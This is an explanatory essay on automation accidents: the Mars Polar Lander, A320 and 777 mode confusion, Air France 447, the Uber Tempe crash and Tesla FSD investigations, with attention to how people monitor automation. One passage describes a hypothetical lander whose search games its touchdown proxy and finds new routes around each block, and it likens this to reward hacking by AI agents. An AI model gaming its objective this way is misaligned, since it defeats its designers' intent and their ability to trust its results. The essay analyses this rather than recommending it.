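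JPL traced the fault to a requirement that nobody copied into the software specification. Under the requirements for the whole lander, the software could not use the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, which the engineers later changed to 40. Because this rule was missing from the software specification, the programmers didn't build it in and the testers didn't test for it. Another requirement, based on experience from earlier missions, was for the software to start reading the sensors well in advance so that the processor's workload stayed constant.

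The engineers had several chances to find the fault. A test in June 1997 showed the false signals, but two weeks later the programmers reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A 1998 test of the legs with the real software might have revealed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a team listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible way to lose the spacecraft, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. Money was tight throughout, with a budget of about half the cost of the previous Mars lander.

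A test of the next lander, which was planned for 2001, revealed the fault. An engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early and released it, and the engines later shut down too soon. The 2001 software received the missing instruction, which resets the stored value before each check. The board's first recommendation for that lander was to have it send data during its descent.

### What formal analysis can and cannot catch

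Testing alone would be a poor way to find such faults because a large program can have too many states to check. Leveson's model of TCAS II, a system that warns airliners of possible collisions, has about 10<sup>40</sup> states. Checking a billion of them a second would take more than 10<sup>23</sup> years. In formal requirements analysis, engineers instead write the requirements in mathematical notation and use proofs or software tools to look for contradictions, missing combinations of inputs and values outside their permitted range, without checking the states one by one.

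This could have caught two of the three faults. An analysis of ranges that included Ariane 5's trajectory and the limit of 32,767 would have shown that the number didn't fit. An analysis of the lander's software would have found the sequence in the table above if it had included the rule that no signal from above 40 metres may count. But the specifications the engineers were using left out the trajectory and the 40-metre rule, and without them neither analysis would have found a contradiction.

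A blog post by egdaylight quotes Leveson on this limit. She says formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models", and that no complete formal models exist for complex physical systems. Even if an engineer had proved that the A320's spoiler software exactly matched its specified condition, flight 2904 would still have left the runway. To find the fault in that condition, somebody had to know that an aircraft can be on the ground at 170 knots while its wings still carry most of its weight. The analysis may prompt people to ask about such a situation, but they have to get the physics from elsewhere.

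### Whether the label fits everything

Some faults are not specification errors, even though a missing requirement is easy to find in hindsight. Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost ten weeks before the lander, flew too deep into the Martian atmosphere because of a navigation error. The specification was correct, but the contractor did not follow it. Young told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the contractor had supplied data in English units "rather than the specified metric units" (*Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*).

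Polar Lander's radio software had a similar fault, which probably played no part in the crash. The software was supposed to switch to a spare receiver if no command arrived for a certain time. After landing, however, it started the timer only once a command had arrived, so it could not detect a receiver that had broken on the way down. JPL found that the requirements were much like those of other missions and that the design was wrong. Leveson's claim would be true by definition if these faults counted as specification errors just because better requirements would have included a check on the units or spelled out the timer's logic. "Specification" would then mean anything that might have prevented the accident.

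Somebody had written the correction for Polar Lander's touchdown fault beforehand, so the fault passes the test of whether that was possible. The existing correction also makes the case harder to classify. Leveson counts the software as having met its requirements, and it did meet the software specification, but it violated the requirements for the whole lander. Ariane 5 also passes the test, because its planned trajectory existed and the Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

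The Warsaw accident is less clear. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots in wind shear, while Airbus's allowed only 15. Leyman calculated that the braking logic worked up to about 23 knots above the normal approach speed, so anyone who compared that figure with Lufthansa's limit could have seen that the margin was thin. But the accident also involved a raised wheel, a strong tailwind, a flooded runway and worn tyres, and a requirement to cope with all of these at once is much easier to write now than it was in 1992.

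### A wrong rule and a wrong objective

In all three accidents, the software followed fixed rules. The A320's condition for unlocking the spoilers has four terms, each true or false, which gives 16 combinations. Seven unlock the spoilers and the other nine keep them locked. An engineer could print those nine on one page and check whether the aircraft might be on the ground in each case. It's possible that nobody would think to ask the right question, but the list would include every combination that keeps the spoilers locked. Once somebody found a wrong entry, they could correct it permanently.

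Other systems have an objective and search for actions that achieve it. For example, a lander's software might try out sequences of commands in a simulator and keep the one that produces a touchdown signal soonest. Its designers want a quick, safe landing. But if the simulator includes the jolt from the legs unfolding, the search may find that unfolding them at 1,500 metres produces the signal sooner than any real landing. Mars Polar Lander used the same proxy, but its false signal was an unlucky side effect of unfolding the legs, whereas the search would select that action because it produces the false signal.

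The designers could respond by ignoring all signals from above 40 metres. The search might then produce a sequence in which the lander dives to 40 metres and unfolds its legs there. They could forbid that as well, but with ten possible commands at each of 20 steps there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, too many to list. A lasting repair has to change the objective, for example by scoring the lander's speed and condition when it comes to rest, though the new objective may also have gaps.

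Searching also has advantages. The A320's rule had no useful response to an aircraft with one compressed strut and sliding tyres. A system that searched for the shortest safe stop, with an accurate model of lift and water, might have found a way to stop that the designers had not thought of. But it would be harder to approve, because the designers could not list its actions in advance.

Both the fixed rule and the wrong objective are specification errors, so supporters of the complexity explanation can count both as examples. But when its designers block one route, the imaginary lander finds another, as Omohundro predicted machines with goals would. It does this without any representation of its designers or their wishes, and an AI agent can exploit a flaw in its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, in the same way. Finding ways around obstacles therefore shows that a system is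 searching for something, but not that it is acting against its operators' known wishes.

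## Mode confusion: when operators misread what the automation is doing

A correct rule can still cause an accident if the operator thinks a different rule is in force. Most automated systems have several modes, settings that determine how the system responds to the same input. In mode confusion, the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. The operator then gives a command suited to the mode they have in mind, but the system carries it out according to its actual mode.

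*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a case of mode confusion in Degani's own car. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot to let the car slow down on the ramp, which ended in a curve and a busy intersection. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car. Luckily, the intersection was empty.

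### One missing variable

Engineers describe such a device as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and a rule for what each event does in each state. Two states of the cruise control explain the incident.

| State of the cruise control | What the driver can see | What happens when the driver lifts his foot |
|---|---|---|
| On, with no speed set | The switch is on | The car keeps slowing down |
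| On and set to 40, with the driver pressing the accelerator | The switch is on | The car slows to 40, then the cruise control takes over |

The machine follows a fixed rule in both states, but the display doesn't show whether the cruise control has a speed to return to. The two states therefore look identical, and the same action has two possible results. Even a driver who understood the design perfectly and checked every switch couldn't tell which result to expect without remembering what he had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani argue that no display should depend on that kind of memory. A light that came on whenever a speed was engaged would have shown the driver which state the cruise control was in.

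It also matters that the car changed state by itself. The return to 40 happened when the car reached a certain speed, whereas every other change in this cruise control follows directly from something the driver does with a pedal or button, which gives him a reason to think about it.

Autopilots have many more modes, and more of these automatic changes. The table shows a much simplified autopilot with four modes for controlling height.

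| Mode | What the autopilot does | Automatic change | If the pilot now selects a lower altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | Stays at the present altitude | None | Nothing happens until the pilot also chooses a way down |
| Vertical speed | Descends at a selected rate | To capture, near the selected altitude | It continues at the same rate to the new altitude |
| Altitude capture | Levels off at the selected altitude | To hold, on reaching it | It changes to open descent |
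| Open descent | Descends with the engines idling | To capture, near the selected altitude | It continues to the new altitude with the engines idling |

The result of selecting a lower altitude therefore depends on the current mode, which may itself depend on how high the aircraft is. The entry for altitude capture comes from a real accident, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore selected a lower altitude, probably without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The autopilot went into open descent and the engines went to idle. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, too late for the engines to recover.

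Unlike Degani's car, the A320 displayed its mode, but the pilots would have had to look for a change they had no reason to expect.

### What pilots know about their autopilots

To study pilots of the Boeing 737-300, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, watched ten crews training for the aircraft, and tested 20 pilots in a simulator.

Only 135 pilots answered the questionnaire, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so the answers are better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. In 28 reports, pilots described mode changes that they had not commanded. Most often, the autopilot had been holding a selected rate of climb or descent and changed mode to protect the speed, which had drifted too far from its target. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

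In the simulator, each pilot flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as co-pilot and air traffic controller. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were about to finish their training. The researchers built problems into the flight and asked questions along the way.

One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, pushes the throttles forward to takeoff power. A pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step.

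| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route | Fewer than six had any difficulty |
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | Sixteen did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | Fifteen missed at least one |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Fifteen did not know |
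| Leave approach mode during the final descent | Seven knew no way to do it, and three knew all three ways |

The takeoff result needs caution because the pilots only described what they would do. Two of the sixteen said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. But the researchers also saw pilots miss a problem as it happened. During the final descent, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides aircraft to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. The only sign was that a pointer and two guidance bars had disappeared.

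Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it. But the experienced pilots did not do much better on most of the harder problems. Some seemed surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

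These gaps lead to automation surprises, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate command and gives weak feedback, and its users do not fully understand how it works. Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, which may leave them little time to recover.

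When automation surprises pilots, it can seem to be disobeying them. Woods and Sarter cite a joking definition of a software agent as a program with such an obscure interface that the user must "think of it as a quirky, but powerful, person". Pilots also complain that flight computers "drop" points from a planned route on their own. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 surprises that airline crews had reported to a US safety database in 2012. They could identify a trigger for eleven cases of dropped points, and in all eleven the pilots' own actions had triggered the drop.

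### Air Inter 148: two meanings of 33

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew began their final descent from 5,000 feet. About a minute later, the aircraft flew into a mountain at 2,620 feet, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The crew had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. A320 pilots could set a descent as an angle, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode, using the same knob and display window for both. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

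At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree slope descends about 820 feet a minute. The French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) puts the planned descent at about 800 feet a minute, but the aircraft under investigation descended at 3,300 feet a minute. At the planned rate, it would still have been above 4,000 feet after a minute, and the top of the mountain was at 2,710 feet.

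The investigators never proved how this rate was selected. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls two explanations "quite probable". The first is mode confusion. The crew may have believed they were in flight path angle mode because they forgot to press the button that changes modes, or pressed an identical button, next to the knob, that changes the units of altitude. The second is that the crew knew they were in vertical speed mode but dialled in 33 because they were thinking of the figure from their briefing. The investigators thought a fault in the control panel "not very probable", but they couldn't rule it out. Eight months after the accident, a faulty panel caused three incidents at the same airline, although it was the only known fault of its kind in over a million flight hours.

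Whichever explanation is right, the design made the error easy to make and hard to notice. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters showing the mode. The mode button was some distance from the knob, so a pilot could easily be interrupted between choosing a mode and choosing a value. One click of the knob changed the setting by a tenth of a degree in one mode and by 100 feet a minute in the other. At approach speed, the second change is more than three times as steep as the first.

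The crew did have other clues. The vertical speed reading should have turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was going too fast, but apparently he did not ask why it was speeding up. Both pilots were busy trying to line up with the runway. The guidance bars on the main display were centred, as on a normal approach, because the autopilot was following the selected descent exactly.

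The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The investigators cite an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours to understand the limits of their knowledge of such an aircraft. The two pilots had had little chance to practise with flight path angle mode, which was new with the A320 and which Air Inter rarely needed. They had also changed their landing plan a few minutes earlier and were hardly talking to each other.

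Nobody had put together the existing information about this problem. At least two other crews had confused the same modes without crashing, but neither the manufacturer nor the authorities that had certified the aircraft knew about these incidents. One airline had forbidden its pilots to use flight path angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle on hold

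On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

The aircraft was too high on approach, so the captain selected a mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew have set. They had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot started a climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

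In flight level change, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The captain thought it was still controlling the speed. In most other situations it would have been, and it would have moved the levers forward again after he pulled them back and let go. The pilots who answered Sarter and Woods's takeoff question made the opposite mistake, expecting the throttles to stay back when they would have advanced.

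The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103. The 777 had a function that could reactivate the autothrottle at low speed, but it did not work in hold mode. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the crew's actions as the probable cause. They managed the descent badly, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not watch the speed closely enough and abandoned the landing too late. The NTSB listed several contributing factors, including the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, fatigue, and poor supervision by the instructor. Boeing disagreed that the automation had contributed, and pointed to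 more than 55 million safe landings by aircraft with the same system.

### The dispute over "pilot error"

Boeing makes the common argument that the displays showed the mode, that thousands of other crews had coped with it, and that the pilots had other instruments that should have warned them. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 paper's claim that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft". The investigation of Air Inter 148 also gives this view some support. The investigators criticised the A320's controls at length but could not show that the layout had directly caused the accident.

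Woods and Sarter describe these accidents as breakdowns in coordination between the pilot and the machine. They reject blaming either the pilot or too much automation, because both views treat the pilot and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed. They also point out that hindsight makes the clue the pilot missed look far more obvious than it was. If the same error keeps occurring with different pilots, replacing the pilot will not remove it. The Air Inter investigators had evidence of such a recurring error, since many pilots selected the wrong descent mode or value while training on the A320.

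Trippe and Mauro identified a trigger for 213 surprises, and in 140 of these, or 66%, it was an action by the pilots. In 73 of the 140 cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 28 they were dealing with an equipment problem. In the remaining 39 cases, or 18% of the 213, the pilots set off the surprise without any outside prompting. How strongly the figures support pilot error as an explanation therefore depends on whether prompted actions are included. The reports are voluntary and come from the pilots themselves, who may be inclined to mention what prompted them.

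Boeing's 55 million landings show that accidents with this autothrottle are very rare, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a confusing mode could double the risk of such a rare event and hardly change the total number of accidents. A better test would put other qualified crews in the same situation, with the original design and with a changed one, and compare how often they make the error.

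The autothrottle's design explains why the engines were idling on Asiana 214, but not why nobody in the cockpit reacted while the speed fell more than 30 knots below its target. Checking the speed on approach is among the first things any pilot learns. The NTSB thought the crew failed to do so because of their expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. Only some of these factors relate to Boeing's design of the autothrottle.

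Neither aircraft was working against its crew. Once a crew knows which mode the automation is in, they can change it, and the automation will not try to continue its previous behavior another way.

### What helps

After Air Inter 148, Airbus changed the display so that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300", according to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The two extra digits make it much harder to mistake a rate for an angle. They won't help a pilot who isn't looking at the display, so the investigators also wanted warnings that attract attention. Trippe and Mauro suggest displays that show where the automation will take the aircraft, so pilots can spot an error before the aircraft moves. After Asiana 214, the NTSB called for better warnings when an aircraft is getting too low and slow.

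Fewer or simpler modes would leave operators less to misread. In *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, Vakil and Hansman (2000) asked pilots which mode changes they found difficult, then scored each change by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Changing from a programmed route to a selected heading scores 2, for example, while one common way of levelling off scores 5. The changes that pilots found difficult had high scores. This suggests where designers should simplify, but it does not prove that simpler logic would prevent accidents. Removing a mode also removes an option. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude, and experienced pilots chose between them according to how much time they had.

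Training can fill some of the gaps. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) records that, a month after the Strasbourg crash, the French authorities had already warned airlines about confusing the two descent modes. Trippe and Mauro want pilots to learn what each mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it will do when it reaches a target. The main obstacle is time. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Fewer late changes from air traffic control would also help, since such changes came before about a third of the surprises with a known trigger.

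The best statistical evidence is for the ground proximity warning system, which has nothing to do with modes. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, whatever the reason. In the five years before the United States required it, airliners there flew into the ground while still under control an average of 2.8 times a year. The FAA counts only three such accidents from 1979 to 1989. Other things changed too, including air traffic procedures, but the drop is large.

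Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system to its A320s, partly because early versions gave so many false alarms. On flight 148, it would have sounded about 18 seconds before the crash. The crew would have needed about six seconds to react and the aircraft seven to stop descending, so in theory there was time to avoid the crash. The investigators refused to conclude that the system would have saved the flight. If the crew had been used to false alarms at Strasbourg, they would probably have ignored a real one.

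Pilots can also turn the automation off. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, 45% of crews who had been using it switched to manual control after a surprise. That works only if they are still good at flying by hand, and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 raised doubts about whether pilots who seldom fly manually can take over in an emergency.

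## Monitoring and takeover: people as the backup for automation

When an autopilot disconnects by itself, something has usually gone wrong already, and the pilot has to take over all its work at once. Designers of airliners, chemical plants and test cars all rely on somebody to watch the automation and step in when it can't handle a situation.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes this job harder. Most of her examples came from chemical plants and similar industries, where designers tended to see operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. But the designers could remove only the tasks they knew how to automate, which left operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", including whatever the designers had not foreseen.

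### The ironies of automation

An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the temperature swing above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years watching a computer control the process may be a beginner again. They can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so when something is wrong.

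Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In manual plants, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency has to act before having time to do that.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems reliably. Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, she wrote that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. This slightly overstates what Mackworth found. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and pressed a key when it took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and slightly over 25% after that. Even 15% would be far too many if each one were a fault in a reactor. Bainbridge concluded that audible alarms would have to replace human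 monitoring, which leaves the question of who would notice when an alarm had stopped working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even a fully attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it decides faster than a person can, and from more data. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the company may have bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Crews of Patriot air defence batteries were in this position, with very little time to question a computer's identification of a target.

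Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator. She thought the automation should stop the process by itself where stopping is cheap and simple. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. If a failure would develop within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and the process is already out of control when the operator takes over.

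Training has limits, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to supply intelligence. By her reasoning, operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

### Two experiments

Bainbridge was reasoning from other people's studies. Later experiments support her on some points more than on others.

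In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a test of complacency, the tendency to stop checking automation that usually works. In their main experiment, 24 people used a simple computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants, while for others it switched between good and poor performance every ten minutes. The first group noticed 33% of the faults that the system missed, and the second noticed 82%. In a further experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and this difference disappeared.

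People with other work to do therefore seem to shift their attention away from automation that behaves consistently. This is often sensible, so the habit is hard to train away. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting automation if designers made it fail now and then to keep them alert. The experiment also had many more faults than real life, since the gauges went wrong 16 times every ten minutes, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a serious failure.

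Bainbridge had predicted that both manual and cognitive skills would decay, but a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues found that pilots' manual skills held up better. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

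### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later, over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, the tubes that measure speed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The blockage lasted about a minute. The aircraft crashed into the ocean, killing everyone on board, and it took two years to recover the flight recorders from the sea floor. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the times below from those recorders.

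| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves for a rest, and two co-pilots take over |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up, and the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:51 | The aircraft has climbed steeply from 35,000 feet and the stall warning starts again. It continues for 54 seconds, while the pilot applies full power and keeps pulling back |
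| About 02:11:45 | The captain returns. The measured speeds become so low that the computers reject them, and the warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| After 02:12:15 | The pilot lowers the nose, the speeds become valid again and the warning returns |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

Normally, an A330's computers won't let a pilot stall the aircraft, however hard he pulls back. The same protection pushed the nose down on Qantas 72 because of false data. On flight 447, the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed and reasonably stopped relying on them. But they could not provide the protection without reliable speeds, so they switched to a set of rules called alternate law, which allows a stall. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, in an aircraft that had just become easier to lose control of.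 If they had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have flown on.

The stall warning then became misleading. The software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. This rule is harmless on a taxiway, but flight 447 was falling with its nose up, at an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees, and air met the speed probes at such a steep angle that they measured less than 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the pilot pulled back, which made the stall worse, and started again when he lowered the nose, which was needed to recover. The specification did not cover an aircraft so deeply stalled in flight.

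It can't explain the whole accident, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a break while the pilot kept pulling the nose up. Neither co-pilot said that the aircraft was stalling. The BEA found that they had no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also thought the guidance bars on the display, which kept disappearing and coming back, may have led the pilot to hold the nose up. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the design did not make a crash inevitable.

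The pilot's first movements were rough, as Bainbridge would have expected from someone out of practice. But for most of the four minutes and 23 seconds, nobody worked out what the aircraft was doing, which is closer to what Casner's pilots found difficult. It was hardest for the captain, who came in more than a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling, its speed readings were being rejected and a warning had just stopped.

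### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Its response |
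|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | None, at about 44 miles an hour |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then several changes between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, moving into the car's path | A one-second delay |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the path | An alert to the driver and gentle slowing |

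The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, as if it had just detected her, even though she was crossing the road steadily. It was also not designed to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for them would have been dangerous. During that second, the software could check the hazard or find another path, and the driver could take over. But the software alerted the driver only after the delay. By then, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, and in such cases it was designed only to alert the driver and slow the car gradually.

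A rough calculation shows the effect of the one-second delay. At 44 miles an hour, a car covers about 20 metres a second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in about 28 metres. Herzberg was about 50 metres ahead when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and about 22 metres ahead when it detected the danger, too close for a full stop. But if the brakes had come on fully at that point, the car would have hit her at less than 20 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving. In most of Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system would have prevented the collision.

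The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each car but later removed one. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

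Watching television at the wheel is worse than a lapse of attention, and the driver knew the rules. But Uber had given one person a boring task that Bainbridge considered beyond human ability, and had built into the software a delay that relied on the driver doing that task well. The data contain no sign that the software was pursuing an aim of its own. It followed its rules, including the programmed delay.

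### The Texas crash of June 2026

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed through the brick wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system. Drivers who use it must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

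The NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in Texas had overridden the self-driving software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour. Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary. The driver now faces a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says*.

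Without the recording, people could easily have concluded that the car drove itself into the house. A driver may believe this too, since people who press the wrong pedal often think they are braking. The pedal data can't show why this driver pressed the accelerator, but they do show that the speed came from the pedal and not from the software.

That conclusion depends on the pedal sensor being accurate, because a recorder stores whatever the sensor sends. On Qantas 72, one of the data units sent false readings. Some Tesla owners have long suspected a similar fault in their cars. A petition to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, argued that a flaw in the electronics could make an estimated 2.2 million vehicles accelerate by themselves. NHTSA rejected it on 4 December 2026 because it found no link between the supposed flaw and the incidents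 it had reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). It considered driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, the likely cause. NHTSA had turned down an earlier petition about sudden acceleration for lack of evidence (NHTSA, 2021).

Another petitioner argued that Tesla's design makes drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal, partly because of one-pedal driving, in which the car slows down when the driver lifts off the accelerator and seldom needs the brake pedal. NHTSA rejected that petition in March 2026. These decisions about pedals and electronics do not settle how well Tesla's software drives or how well it warns the person supervising it.

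### What federal investigators are still examining

The more advanced of NHTSA's two larger investigations into FSD concerns fog, glare and dust, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. FSD detects the road with cameras alone and is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for them.

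On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, and added six more incidents for review. In July, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Parts of the letter raise problems that Bainbridge described. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had made the cameras ineffective, or that it was up to them to intervene. It asks why Tesla changed the warning for poor visibility from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Bainbridge wanted audible alarms because people can't keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. NHTSA also asks about promotional posts, including a video Elon Musk shared of a driver making espresso while the car drives, which could give viewers the impression that they have little reason to watch the road.

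NHTSA opened the other investigation, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles, in October 2025 (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and described cars that ran red lights or drove against traffic. These complaints are about what the software did while it was in control, so the pedal data from Katy are not relevant to them. NHTSA is also investigating the Katy crash, as one of 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance over the past decade.

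Outsiders can't check many other crashes the way the NTSB did in Texas. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but the company blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with redacted records in three more cases.

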